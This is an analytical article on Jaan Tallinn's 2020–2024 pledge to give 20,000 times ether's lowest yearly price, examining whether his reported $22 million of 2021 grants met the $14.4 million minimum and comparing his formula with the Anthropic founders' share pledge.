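# Jaan Tallinn's philanthropic pledge and his 2021 giving

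## What Tallinn promised and how to work out the amount

Jaan Tallinn is an Estonian programmer and investor who helped build the internet-calling service Skype and later became a major funder of work on existential risk, the risk that some event wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. In 2020 he published a pledge to give away, in each year from 2020 through 2024, at least 20,000 times that year's lowest price of the cryptocurrency ether (ETH). The minimum for 2021 came to $14.4 million, and Tallinn reported grants of $22 million.

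### Tallinn and his money

Tallinn was a founding engineer of both Skype and Kazaa, an earlier file-sharing program, according to the speaker biography for *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2020*, a conference talk. He invested money from Skype in technology start-ups, and his early investments included DeepMind, the London AI company now owned by Google's parent. In a *Fortune* profile, *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, Kahn (2020) traces Tallinn's worry about superhuman AI to his time as a DeepMind investor. Tallinn later co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute in Massachusetts. When a reader asked him about longevity research, he ranked prolonging lives below reducing existential risk, but he called both very important and was happy to fund both.

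By 2020 Tallinn kept most of his personal wealth in cryptocurrency. He told Kahn this while explaining an unusual gift to Faculty AI, a London company that builds machine-learning systems for businesses and governments. His investment firm already owned just under 9% of Faculty, but this money was a donation for research on making present-day AI fairer and easier to understand. He gave 350 ether in January 2018, then worth about $434,000, and 50 bitcoins in March 2020, then worth about $316,000. He said that if he had sold the coins first, he would have owed capital gains tax and had less to give.

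The tax applies to an asset's gain in value when its owner sells it. At a hypothetical rate of 20%, selling coins that cost $100,000 and are now worth $1 million would leave $820,000 to donate, while donating the coins themselves would give the recipient the full $1 million. This explains why Faculty received coins, but not why Tallinn tied a five-year pledge to the price of ether. Kahn's profile does not mention the pledge.

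Ether is the currency of Ethereum, a blockchain, which is a public record of transactions that many computers keep together without a bank. Users pay in ether to have the network process their transactions, and traders buy and sell it for dollars on exchanges. In the short run, traders' mood tends to move the price more than use of the network does, according to Fortune's *Price of Ethereum* (2026). The size of a pledge tied to the price of ether can therefore change a lot from one year to the next.

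### The terms of the pledge

*Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge*, a one-sentence post from 2020 on the forum LessWrong, pointed readers to a page on Tallinn's website with his policies as a donor and a "concrete commitment" for 2020–2024. He wrote that he had prepared the page "for common knowledge". The terms needed to calculate the amount also appear in his overviews, short posts each April or May in which he reported the previous year's grants. He doesn't explain in them why he chose ether, the yearly low or the number 20,000.

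Tallinn's pledge sets a separate minimum dollar amount for his giving in each calendar year. It does not require him to give or hold ether.

Only endpoint grants count towards the minimum. Tallinn doesn't define the phrase in his overviews, but it is fairly clear from how he treats awkward cases that a grant counts when it reaches the organisation or person that will use the money, and that a transfer to an intermediary does not count by itself. Suppose he sends $1 million to a fund, which passes on $600,000 and keeps the rest for later. On this reading, he has made $600,000 of endpoint grants so far. When he reported his 2021 total, he warned that some of the money had gone to re-granting organisations, which use what they receive to make grants to others, and that part of it probably did not belong in the total.

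Tallinn also changed slightly how he reports overheads. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2025) listed administration and the development of philanthropic software separately, on top of the endpoint grants. *Jaan Tallinn's 2023 Philanthropy Overview* had included such costs in the headline figure for endpoint grants, then given a second figure without them. The two figures differed by less than 2% of the total, so the choice hardly affects whether he kept the promise, but it does mean that the definition of "endpoint grant" is slightly loose.

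### How the grants were chosen

Much of Tallinn's giving went through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which runs grant rounds in which several donors consider the same applicants. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative had earlier made grants from his donations, before it decided to hand that work to others.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) uses the S-process, short for "Simulation Process", in its funding rounds. The round in the second half of 2020 had six recommenders, who assessed the applications, and three funders: Tallinn, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb and SFF itself. SFF's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020) describes the steps.

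Each recommender began by writing down a marginal value function for every application, a curve showing how much good one more dollar would do for an applicant, given what the applicant had already received. The first $50,000 for a small institute might do a great deal of good and the tenth $50,000 very little. The recommenders then discussed the applications and revised their curves. The funders also drew curves, which showed how much they valued letting each recommender direct another dollar of their money. A spreadsheet used both sets of curves to simulate many ways the funders might have delegated their money, and the grant amounts were based on the results. In that round the funders could also make some final adjustments.

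The design favours an applicant that one recommender is excited about over an applicant that everybody finds acceptable. Any recommender could veto the group's public endorsement of a grant but could not stop a funder from making it, so Tallinn kept control of his own money. He was the largest funder in the round, and the published recommendations in his name add up to about $2.7 million out of $3.6 million. The two largest were $779,000 for the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and $543,000 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the safety of smarter-than-human AI.

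Some of the published grants also show that the formal recipient isn't necessarily the endpoint. Tallinn's $209,000 grant for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute formally went to another charity, Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs, but the institute would use the money. This is different from a grant to a fund that has yet to decide who should get the money.

### The formula

The rule fits on one line:

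commitment = 20,000 × the lowest ETH price of the year, in dollars

Tallinn used $718.11 as the lowest price for 2021. Multiplying that by 20,000 gives $14,362,200, which he reported as $14.4 million. In his overviews for 2023 and 2024, he did the same calculation with those years' lowest prices.

Tallinn promised to give the value of 20,000 ether at the year's lowest price, *m*, rather than 20,000 ether itself, which would usually cost him more. If he paid for his grants by selling ether at price *p*, he would need to sell 20,000 × *m* / *p* coins. This is never more than 20,000, because *p* is never below *m*. At twice the year's low, he would need to sell 10,000 coins.

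A donor who starts the year with 20,000 ether can therefore always afford the commitment, leaving aside tax and fees, no matter which day he sells. A later rise in the price doesn't change the year's low. If the price falls below what he sold for, the commitment falls with it, and he has more dollars than he needs.

### A limit that can only fall

The final commitment cannot be known until the year ends, because the price might set a new low on 31 December. But 20,000 times the lowest price so far is always an upper limit, since later trading can lower the minimum but not raise it. A donor who gives that amount has therefore kept the promise.

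Suppose ether opens the year at $1,000, falls to $600 in June and ends at $2,000. The upper limit is $20 million in January and drops to $12 million in June, where it stays despite the later recovery. A donor who gave $20 million in January would be certain to meet the pledge, but would give $8 million more than it required. By waiting until July, the donor could give $12 million with the same certainty. Waiting never increases the amount required, but it means the recipients get their money later.

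Waiting would have made almost no difference in 2021, because ether's low for the year came right at the start. Convex Trade's *Ethereum in 2021*, which uses one price per day, puts the low at $730.37 on 1 January. The Block's *ETH breaks above $900 to highs not seen since February 2018* (2021) reported that ether stood at $905.45 on the exchange Coinbase Pro on the morning of 3 January, after rising 21% in 24 hours, so the price a day earlier must have been about $750. The price did not return to that level. The lowest daily price that Convex Trade records for February is $1,369.04, and the lows for March, April and May are higher still. Tallinn's figure of $718.11 therefore almost certainly dates from 1 or 2 January.

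Within the first few days of 2021, Tallinn could work out that his commitment for the year would be at most about $14.4 million, though it could still end up smaller. He then had nearly twelve months to make the grants.

### Whose price?

Convex Trade's low is $12.26 above the one Tallinn used. *Ethereum Price History*, a table of yearly highs and lows from the American finance company SoFi, matches his figure to the cent. Tallinn did not name a price source when he reported the 2021 result. Ether has no single official price because each exchange records its own trades, and the differences can be large at extreme moments. In January 2021, the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog (2021) reproduced a list of ether's record highs on nine exchanges. Eight were between $1,420 and $1,440, and Kraken's was $1,595.

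The minimum also depends on how often one checks the price. A series with one price per day will miss a dip that lasts an hour, which is probably why Convex Trade's low is the higher of the two. Checking more exchanges or shorter intervals can lower the minimum, and therefore the commitment, but never raise it. A precise pledge would name a price source and specify whether brief dips count.

The choice of price hardly matters for 2021. Convex Trade's price would make the commitment $14,607,400, which is $245,200 (1.7%) more than Tallinn's figure and still far below the $22 million he reported giving.

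### Did the formula apply in 2020?

The commitment for 2020, the first year of the pledge, is less clear. Tallinn reported $4.3 million of endpoint grants that year and said this exceeded his minimum commitment by about two times. His summary did not give an ETH price or show the multiplication, so readers have to work backwards from those figures to estimate the commitment.

SoFi lists ether's 2020 low as $95.18, so the formula gives $1,903,600. $4.3 million is 2.3 times that, which is close enough to "about two times", but a flat minimum of $2 million would fit just as well, with a ratio of 2.15. SoFi's 2020 figures may be unreliable, because the listed high of $533 is hard to reconcile with a price of about $730 on the first day of 2021. The low could still be right if the table only missed a rise at the end of the year.

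My best reading of these numbers would be that the formula is consistent with 2020 without being confirmed for it.

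## Counting the 2021 grants against the commitment

Tallinn posted his overview for 2021 on 28 April 2022, reporting $22 million of endpoint grants against the commitment of $14.4 million. He included his warning about re-granting organisations and said he had left an ongoing "substantial charitable project" out of the total.

According to the reported figures, Tallinn gave about 1.53 times what he had pledged. Even if he had overcounted by $7.6 million, a bit more than a third of the total, he would still have kept the pledge.

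### The money for re-granters

The re-granting organisations received $1.9 million of the total. Tallinn listed the Long-Term Future Fund, the EA Infrastructure Fund, Impetus Grants and "PPF". He did not work out how much of the money to exclude, since his giving was well above the commitment either way.

A donor's transfer and the final grant can fall in different years. Suppose Tallinn sends a fund $1 million in December 2021 and the fund grants it to researchers in March 2022. If only endpoint grants count, the $1 million counts toward 2022. A donor who counts both the 2021 transfer and the 2022 grants counts the same money twice.

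How much this matters depends on how quickly each organisation passes money on. The Long-Term Future Fund makes mostly small grants throughout the year to people working on risks to humanity's long-term future. The EA Infrastructure Fund supports projects that help the effective altruism movement, whose members look for ways to do the most good with their money and careers.

Impetus Grants pays for research on the biology of ageing. The biotech executive Martin Borch Jensen designed it as a $26 million competition, and it had funded 98 grants by the time of the Federation of American Scientists' *An interview with Martin Borch Jensen, Co-founder of Gordian Biotechnology*. The money passes through a charity, the Norn Group. Impetus Grants uses capital calls, so a donor first commits a sum and then sends the cash when it is called. A single donation can therefore have separate dates for the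 promise, the transfer and the grant to a laboratory.

Tallinn didn't spell out "PPF", but it almost certainly stands for the Patient Philanthropy Fund, which the charity Founders Pledge launched on 27 October 2021. Hoeijmakers (2021), in *Announcing the Patient Philanthropy Fund*, used the same abbreviation, and Founders Pledge's *Introducing the Patient Philanthropy Fund* lists Tallinn among the donors who gave the first $1 million. The other candidate is the Players Philanthropy Fund, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has also shortened to PPF in its list of recommendations. It is a poor match for a list of re-granters because SFF lists it as the formal recipient of money for particular projects that SFF's process had already picked.

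The Patient Philanthropy Fund is the clearest case of money that had not reached an endpoint. It invests donations in a low-fee global stock index fund until an exceptional need or opportunity arises. That could take decades, centuries or millennia, according to the EA Forum's article on Founders Pledge, so a 2021 gift may go unspent during Tallinn's lifetime.

Removing the whole $1.9 million leaves a strict total of $20.1 million. This is $5.7 million more than the commitment, or about 1.40 times as much. It is probably too low, because the faster organisations are likely to have granted some of Tallinn's money before the end of December.

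### One fund's receipts

The Long-Term Future Fund's published finances illustrate the problem. The fund received two grants from Tallinn through SFF in 2021, and probably only one of them counts toward his commitment.

*July 2021*, a report on the fund's grants by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, confirmed that the fund had received $675,000 from Tallinn through SFF. The fund made 18 grants worth $982,469 through July, including $200,000 towards a forecasting tournament on existential risks and $177,000 to set up the Centre for the Governance of AI as an independent non-profit. It paid out about $2.1 million more by the end of December. The fund pools its donations, so nobody can trace a particular dollar, but it had plenty of time to grant the $675,000 within the year.

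The other grant was for $1,417,000. *Long-Term Future Fund* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2022), which covers the following months, reports that this money came from SFF's second round of 2021 and arrived "at the end of 2021", as did $2,583,000 from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It names SFF as the source, but SFF's published table lists Jaan Tallinn as the funder. By the time the money came, the fund must have paid most of its 2021 grants from other donations. It could have approved some of them in expectation of the new money, but most of the $1,417,000 probably reached researchers in 2022.

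A re-granter's list of approved grants isn't a perfect record of endpoints either. Bergal and colleagues mention three approved grants, totaling $102,000, that the applicants later withdrew.

### The $1.9 million looks too small

Tallinn's figure for the re-granters seems inconsistent with SFF's tables. Over the two rounds of 2021, SFF recommended that he give $2,092,000 to the Long-Term Future Fund and $699,000 to the EA Infrastructure Fund. These two recommendations total $2,791,000, but Tallinn reported $1.9 million for four re-granters.

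The $1,417,000 grant probably causes the discrepancy. If Tallinn paid the EA Infrastructure Fund its full $699,000 in 2021, those two grants would come to $2,116,000, which exceeds the total of about $1,900,000. The $675,000 and $699,000 grants add up to $1,374,000, which fits within the total and leaves about $526,000 for Impetus Grants and the Patient Philanthropy Fund.

The simplest explanation is that Tallinn booked the $1,417,000 in 2022, perhaps because he sent it at the turn of the year. It would then be missing from the $22 million as well, and the strict total would not change. But he may have included it in the $22 million and forgotten it when he added up the re-granters. In that case, it should also be removed, which would lower the strict total to $18.7 million, or 1.30 times the commitment.

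His list of re-granters also omits at least one, Emergent Ventures India, a grant programme at George Mason University's Mercatus Center. In SFF's second round he funded a $115,000 recommendation for it, an amount too small to make much difference to the total.

### The project Tallinn left out

Tallinn did not name the charitable project he kept out of the 2021 numbers or say what it cost. He wrote that he might report it retroactively in 2023 or 2024, and would likely do so if the price of ether held up, because SFF's S-process could not handle such a large amount alone.

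The reasoning seems to be that a high ether price would produce a high commitment for 2022, and that SFF might not find enough good applicants to meet it. The project could then make up the difference. But ether fell below $1,000 in 2022, and Tallinn met that year's commitment without mentioning the project. He didn't mention it in his overviews for 2023 or 2024 either, and no public account appears to identify it. He may have included it in a later total without labeling it, or never counted it.

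The omission can only make the reported total for 2021 too low, but it could cause a problem for a later year. A donor who spends money in 2021 but counts it toward the 2022 minimum weakens the promise for 2022. Tallinn may have had something more innocent in mind, such as a project that would not make its endpoint grants until later. His one sentence about the omission is compatible with either explanation.

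### What SFF recommended

After each round, SFF publishes a table of recommendations that names the funder of every grant. Most of Tallinn's 2021 giving seems to have gone through these rounds. Most of his 2020 giving did too, according to *Jaan Tallinn's 2020 Philanthropy Overview*.

Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists 27 grants from Tallinn totaling $9,513,000, and $243,000 from the only other funder, Jed McCaleb. The fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists 17 grants from Tallinn totaling $8,859,000, and a combined $750,000 from McCaleb and the Casey and Family Foundation. Tallinn's recommendations for the year therefore total $18,372,000, about 95% of the money in the two tables.

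More than half of that went to seven recipients:

| Recipient | First round | Second round | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $675,000 | $1,417,000 | $2,092,000 |
| Alpenglow Group Limited | $1,013,000 | $885,000 | $1,898,000 |
| LessWrong and Lightcone Infrastructure | $1,055,000 | $380,000 | $1,435,000 |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | – | $1,218,000 | $1,218,000 |
| Center for Applied Rationality | $1,207,000 | – | $1,207,000 |
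| Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters | $175,000 | $979,000 | $1,154,000 |
| David Krueger's research group at Cambridge | $1,000,000 | – | $1,000,000 |

Alpenglow is the company behind the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank on extreme risks. Lightcone Infrastructure runs LessWrong, the forum where Tallinn posts his overviews, so the table lists them as one recipient. The Center on Long-Term Risk studies how to prevent the worst outcomes of new technology, and the Center for Applied Rationality runs workshops on reasoning. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters researches food supplies for catastrophes such as a nuclear winter, and Krueger works on AI safety. The largest recipient is a re-granter, so its case deserves attention.

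If Tallinn paid every grant SFF recommended and counted them all in 2021, about $3.6 million of his $22 million reached grantees by other routes. If he counted the late grant to the Long-Term Future Fund in 2022 instead, the figure is about $5.0 million. Some of that money must have gone to Impetus Grants and the Patient Philanthropy Fund, since neither is in SFF's tables for the year. Some of the rest could be grants that Tallinn made despite a recommender's veto, since SFF doesn't list those.

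### Recommended, paid and counted

The amounts in the tables are recommendations, and SFF said that some grants might not happen if they proved too difficult or slow to arrange, and that it might add others later. The $675,000 and $1,417,000 that the Long-Term Future Fund reported receiving match the tables exactly, which is good evidence that Tallinn generally paid what SFF published, though these are only two of the 44 grants.

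The same grant can also be listed under different names. In the announcement for the first round, a $253,000 grant supports Robert Trager and Joslyn Barnhart's work on AI governance. In its full list of recommendations, the Survival and Flourishing Fund names the Centre for the Governance of AI as the recipient. The amount and the formal receiving charity are the same in both places.

The timing of payments could matter much more. According to *The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open*, a notice on the EA Forum, SFF planned to distribute $8–12 million from the second round at the end of November 2021. A delay of more than about a month would have pushed payments into 2022. If all of Tallinn's second-round payments had been that late and he had counted them in 2021 anyway, removing them would leave $13.1 million, $1.2 million less than he had promised.

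This didn't happen in full, because the largest grant of the round arrived before the end of the year. Tallinn also may not regard a late payment as a problem. When he reported in April 2025 that he had already made over $4 million of endpoint grants that year, he left out "2024 grants that were slow to disburse". He apparently counts a grant in the year he decided to make it, even if the recipient gets the money the following January. By that convention, the whole second round counts toward 2021.

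The convention is reasonable, since a donor can't control how long a university takes to process a gift. But it doesn't quite fit the idea that a grant counts once it reaches the people who will use it. It also makes the missing $1,417,000 harder to explain, because SFF recommended that grant in 2021 and the fund received it in 2021. Tallinn stated the rule only in passing, three years after the 2021 overview, and he may not have applied it consistently.

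### Overheads

Tallinn did not say whether the $22 million included the cost of administration or of developing software for philanthropy. His headline total for 2022, like the one for 2023, did include overheads, which came to about $0.1 million.

Tallinn listed his 2024 costs separately. They were $2.0 million, or nearly 4% of that year's grants, the highest share of the three years. At that rate, costs in 2021 would have been about $0.9 million. If the $22 million included them, subtracting them from the strict total as well would leave $19.2 million, still 1.34 times the commitment.

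Tallinn changed his wording at about the same time. In the overviews for 2021 and 2022 he wrote that he had "made" endpoint grants, and in the next two he wrote that his donations had "funded" them. "Funded" better describes money that passes through a re-granter, because the re-granter makes the endpoint grants. He didn't explain the change, so it might be only stylistic.

### What an outsider can check

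SFF's published tables are enough to show that Tallinn met his commitment, without using his own total, provided that he paid nearly all of the grants. SFF recommended $18,372,000 in his name. Excluding everything for the main re-granters (the Long-Term Future Fund, the EA Infrastructure Fund and Emergent Ventures India) leaves $15,466,000, or 1.08 times the commitment. The margin is only $1.1 million, and it would disappear if a single grant the size of the one to the Center for Applied Rationality had fallen through.

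Recipients' reports can confirm individual payments, as the Long-Term Future Fund's do, but few grantees publish that much detail. American charities' public tax returns generally do not name donors.

Tallinn also posts results on his own website. For 2023 he listed his donations by date, and a reader of his overview for that year used the list to rank the largest, starting with $2.8 million for the Cooperative AI Foundation. A dated list like this could show in which year he booked the $1,417,000. But it is his own record, and outsiders have little to compare it with for the $3.6 million or more that did not go through SFF.

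## What the rise in ether did to the promise and the giving

Ether rose about fiftyfold from its low in 2020 to its high in 2021, then lost about four fifths of its value by mid-2022. The minimum Tallinn had pledged to give for 2021 was based on ether's price early in that rise.

### The price from 2020 to 2022

The cryptocurrency exchange WhiteBIT publishes ether's low and high for each year, and the historical price site MetalCharts averages the daily closing prices. The year-end price for 2021 comes from Convex Trade.

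| Year | Low | Average | High | Year-end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | $95.18 | $308 | $754.30 | about $730 |
| 2021 | $718.11 | $2,779 | $4,891.70 | $3,682.63 |
| 2022 | $896.11 | $1,982 | $3,876.79 | $1,195.68 |

According to MetalCharts' *Ethereum Price in 2020*, ether rose from about $130 to about $730 that year. WhiteBIT and SoFi give the same low for 2020.

Because ether's low for 2021 fell in the first two days of January, the commitment for 2021 depended almost entirely on how ether's price moved in 2020. The fivefold rise during 2021 did not increase it. The value of 20,000 ether rose from $14.6 million on the first day of 2021 to $73.7 million on the last, while the commitment stayed at $14.4 million.

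### From $4.3 million to $22 million

Tallinn's grants grew 5.1-fold between 2020 and 2021, while the average price of ether grew 9-fold. The minimum he had committed to give grew about 7-fold, if giving "about 2x" the minimum in 2020 means that year's minimum was around $2 million. He therefore gave about one and a half times the minimum in 2021, down from about twice the minimum in 2020.

The pledge required a large part of the increase. If Tallinn had repeated his 2020 giving, he would have missed the 2021 minimum by $10.1 million. Instead, his grants rose by $17.7 million, which put him $7.6 million above the minimum. The pledge therefore accounts for at most 57% of the increase, and he might have given all of it without a pledge.

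Measured in ether at each year's average price, Tallinn's giving fell from about 14,000 ether in 2020 ($4.3 million) to about 7,900 in 2021 ($22 million). Tallinn did not say in his overviews which assets he sold or when, so this is only a conversion, but it shows roughly how much easier the boom made it to give a large number of dollars.

### If the pledge had used another price

The $22 million Tallinn gave would cover 20,000 ether at any price up to $1,100. Ether passed that price in January 2021 and stayed above it from February on, so almost any other way of choosing the price would have required him to give more.

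| Price used for 2021 | Ether price | Value of 20,000 ether | $22 million as a share of it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest | $718.11 | $14.4 million | 153% |
| Lowest daily price after January | $1,369.04 | $27.4 million | 80% |
| Average | $2,779 | $55.6 million | 40% |
| Year-end | $3,682.63 | $73.7 million | 30% |
| Highest | $4,891.70 | $97.8 million | 22% |

As the second row shows, if the pledge year had run from February instead of January, the same minimum-price rule would have required nearly twice as much, and $22 million would have fallen $5.4 million short.

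None of this means that Tallinn broke a promise. He published the rule in 2020, before anyone knew how ether's price would change. But the rule was most lenient in 2021, the year of the boom, when "20,000 ether a year" turned out to be a much smaller promise than it sounds. Ether's low that year was only 26% of its average price, compared with 31% in 2020. Tallinn's price was 50% of the year's average for 2022 and 66% for 2023.

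### For and against the lenient rule

The main argument for using the lowest price is that a crash can't make the promise unaffordable. Suppose a donor had promised at the start of 2022 to give $73.7 million, the value of 20,000 ether at the latest price of $3,682.63, and had planned to sell coins when the grants came due. *Ethereum Price in 2022*, a table of prices on the first of each month, lists ether at $1,059.77 on 1 July, so raising the money that day would have taken about 69,500 coins. At the same price, Tallinn's commitment for the whole of 2022 would have taken about 18,800.

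An average-price rule is milder but has a similar problem. A donor who waited until the end of 2022 would have owed $39.6 million, or about 33,200 coins at the closing price.

The donor could avoid this, though, by selling the 20,000 ether in equal daily portions of about 55 coins, which would bring in 20,000 times the average price whatever the market does. Leaving aside tax and fees, a disciplined seller could therefore afford an average-price pledge too. The minimum-price rule works without such a plan, so it suits a donor who wants to keep his coins as long as possible, or who needs to make most of his grants at one or two points in the year.

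The drawback is that most of a short boom doesn't count toward the commitment. A donor who sold 20,000 ether at Convex Trade's high of $4,812.09 on 8 November 2021 would have received $96.2 million. Tallinn's commitments for 2021 and 2022 totaled $34.2 million, so this donor could have met both and kept $62 million. The 2022 crash lowered the next commitment but would not have reduced the proceeds of the sale.

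A lasting rise in ether's price does enter the formula, after a delay. By 2024 the lowest price Tallinn used was $2,100, almost three times the 2021 figure, and the commitment had grown in proportion. One could defend the rule as a way of counting only gains that survive a full year. That is reasonable for a long-term holder of ether but far too lenient for someone who sells near the top.

### The later years

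Tallinn met the minimum in every year of the pledge, by margins that varied a lot.

| Year | Ether price used | Commitment | Reported grants | Grants ÷ commitment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | not stated | about $2 million | $4.3 million | about 2 |
| 2021 | $718.11 | $14.4 million | $22 million | 1.53 |
| 2022 | $993.64 | $19.9 million | $23 million | 1.16 |
| 2023 | $1,190.03 | $23.8 million | $44 million | 1.85 |
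| 2024 | $2,100.00 | $42 million | $51 million | 1.21 |

The commitments add up to about $102 million over the five years and the grants to about $144 million.

In 2022 Tallinn held himself to more than the formula required, and he met that higher commitment. He used a price of $993.64, but WhiteBIT lists a low of $896.11, and MetalCharts' *Ethereum Price in 2022* lists $881.96. With either of these, the commitment would have been $17.9 million or less, about $2 million below his figure. He probably used the lowest daily close for 2022, whereas his price for 2021 matches the lowest trade that WhiteBIT and SoFi record.

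An average-price rule would have required much more. Tallinn would have had to give $6.2 million in 2020, $55.6 million in 2021 and $39.6 million in 2022, all more than he gave. In 2023 he would have had to give $35.9 million, less than the $44 million he gave.

### Did the giving follow the price?

Tallinn's commitments and grants both rose every year, but five rising points are weak evidence of a link, and the grants did not closely follow ether's average price. The average price fell 28.7% in 2022, while his grants rose slightly. It fell another 9.4% in 2023, according to MetalCharts' *Ethereum Price in 2023*, while his grants nearly doubled. At average prices, the 2023 grants were worth about 24,500 ether, three times as many as in 2021.

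SFF's two grant rounds in 2021 didn't follow the price of ether either. SFF recommended that Tallinn give $9.5 million in the first round and $8.9 million in the second. Ether ended June at $2,274.55 and was more than twice as high by early November. If he had set his budget by ether's price, the second round should have been larger.

At the price on 1 May 2022, 20,000 ether were worth $56.6 million, but two months later they were worth $21.2 million. Tallinn gave $23 million that year, a little above the new minimum. He may have planned to give much more and cut back when the requirement fell. But he had given almost the same amount in 2021, so he may instead have been finding about $22 million worth of good grants a year. The totals alone can't show which explanation is right.

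By 2023 something else must have been driving the increase in grants, since they rose by $21 million while the commitment rose by only $3.9 million. It could have been a delayed effect of the boom, if he had sold coins in 2021 and needed time to find recipients, or a greater sense of urgency about AI. In a comment on his 2023 results, he wrote that the top priority was to slow down what he called the "extinction race". More good applicants would also have raised the total.

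Tallinn's remarks suggest that finding good things to fund was often harder than finding the money. In *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview*, he told a reader who asked about the dangers of new software that nearly every attempt to improve the far future carries a risk of bad side effects, because such projects aim at effects many steps away. He later called interventions that are confidently net positive "surprisingly rare". When another reader asked whether he had a plan for spending his money before advanced AI arrived, he said he had none, and that even if he knew money would stop mattering in two years, it wouldn't be obvious what to spend it on.

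### The limits of the S-process

In April 2022, Tallinn said that the S-process could not by itself handle the sums that a high ether price would require. It had just recommended $18.4 million from him over two rounds. Ether was still around $2,800, and a full year at that price would have meant a commitment of about $56 million, three times as much.

More money doesn't create more good applicants. If the same organisations apply, SFF can spend the extra on less valuable grants or look for new applicants, whose applications take up the recommenders' time.

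SFF also began giving through a new programme, Speculation Grants. In January 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, one of the programme's several "Speculators", announced in *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!* that Tallinn had given him $200,000 to direct to charities of his choice (Aaronson, 2022). He asked his blog's readers to pitch charities within a week and promised to commit part of the money to those he liked. A charity still had to apply formally to SFF, and the commitment held only if no other Speculator funded the charity first. SFF would make the payments, and only to registered charities in the United States or Britain.

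The scheme did more to address the shortage of applicants than to distribute large sums. Each Speculator had $200,000 to give, so distributing $10 million would take fifty of them. Aaronson planned to leave AI risk to others at SFF and look for small, little-known charities, in areas from mathematics education to pandemic prevention. He expected his post to lead to far more than $200,000 in donations, because any charity he turned down could still win money from another Speculator or through the ordinary process.

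The shortage of applicants seems to have ended since then. In a remark accompanying his overview for 2024, Tallinn described SFF's funds as "getting ridiculously contested" and gave this as the reason for experimenting with matching pledges, an optional scheme meant to get applicants to raise money from other donors as well.

### After the pledge

Tallinn kept giving after the pledge ended with 2024. He made over $4 million of endpoint grants in the first quarter of 2025 and promised at least $10 million to that year's SFF round. The category totals for the round in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* add up to $34.3 million, with Tallinn as the funder. That total is nearly twice what the S-process recommended from him in all of 2021, so the limit that worried him in 2022 was not permanent. Some of the recommendations may not have become grants.

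If the formula had still applied in 2025, Tallinn's minimum would have been $27.7 million, a third below his commitment for 2024. This is based on WhiteBIT's figure of $1,386.80 for ether's lowest price in 2025. The 2025 round alone would have covered the minimum if Tallinn paid at least 81% of what SFF recommended.

When Tallinn reported that the old formula had ended, he did not announce a new one. It is less clear whether he published an overview for 2025. The 2024 overview was still his latest in February 2026, but this is weak evidence that he stopped, since he had posted all the earlier ones between late April and late May.

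His wealth may also depend much less on ether than it did in 2020. In 2021, the same year as the $22 million of grants, Tallinn led the AI company Anthropic's $124 million Series A, an early funding round. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* quotes his reason for investing in AI companies: "I want to displace money that doesn't care." He came to think this strategy had failed. None of the money he invested counted towards the pledge, because investments are not grants.

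The value of his present stake in Anthropic is uncertain, but it could easily far exceed his past giving. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at its initial public offering price in November 2026. A hypothetical stake of 0.1% would have been worth $1.5 billion, ten times the grants he reported for all five years of the pledge. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*, reports that he wants a moratorium on training AI, which could well lower the value of any shares he still holds.

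### A pledge of shares

Anthropic's seven co-founders have made a different kind of promise, to give away 80% of their wealth. When Fortune (2026) reported it in January, Forbes estimated that each was worth about $3.7 billion, which would make the pledge worth about $21 billion. By October they held about $99 billion in stock, which made the pledge worth nearly $80 billion, according to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). At the November offering price of $83 a share, it was worth $112 billion.

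Unlike Tallinn's formula, a percentage pledge reflects the full gain from a boom. If the founders' shares double in value, so does the amount promised. The founders can still afford the pledge in a crash because they can give the shares themselves. A percentage also shows how much of their wealth they intend to give away, which Tallinn's formula did not, since 20,000 ether could have been most of his coins or a small fraction of them.

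But the founders' pledge has no yearly minimum, so nobody can check in a given year whether they are keeping it. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, reports that Anthropic's filing for the offering describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, with no legal force. The founders have not yet decided the timing, amounts or recipients. Tallinn's published terms don't appear to be legally binding either, but they set a dollar figure and a deadline every December, so others could see if he fell short.

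The choice of price would also matter for the founders. The pledged stock was worth about $131 billion at the close of the first day of trading and about $118 billion two sessions later, so a rule like Tallinn's would already have cut the promise by $13 billion. For now the founders cannot sell most of their shares because of a lockup that lasts up to a year from 18 November 2026. Some shares may become available after about 180 days, so the first large gifts of stock probably won't come before the spring of 2027.
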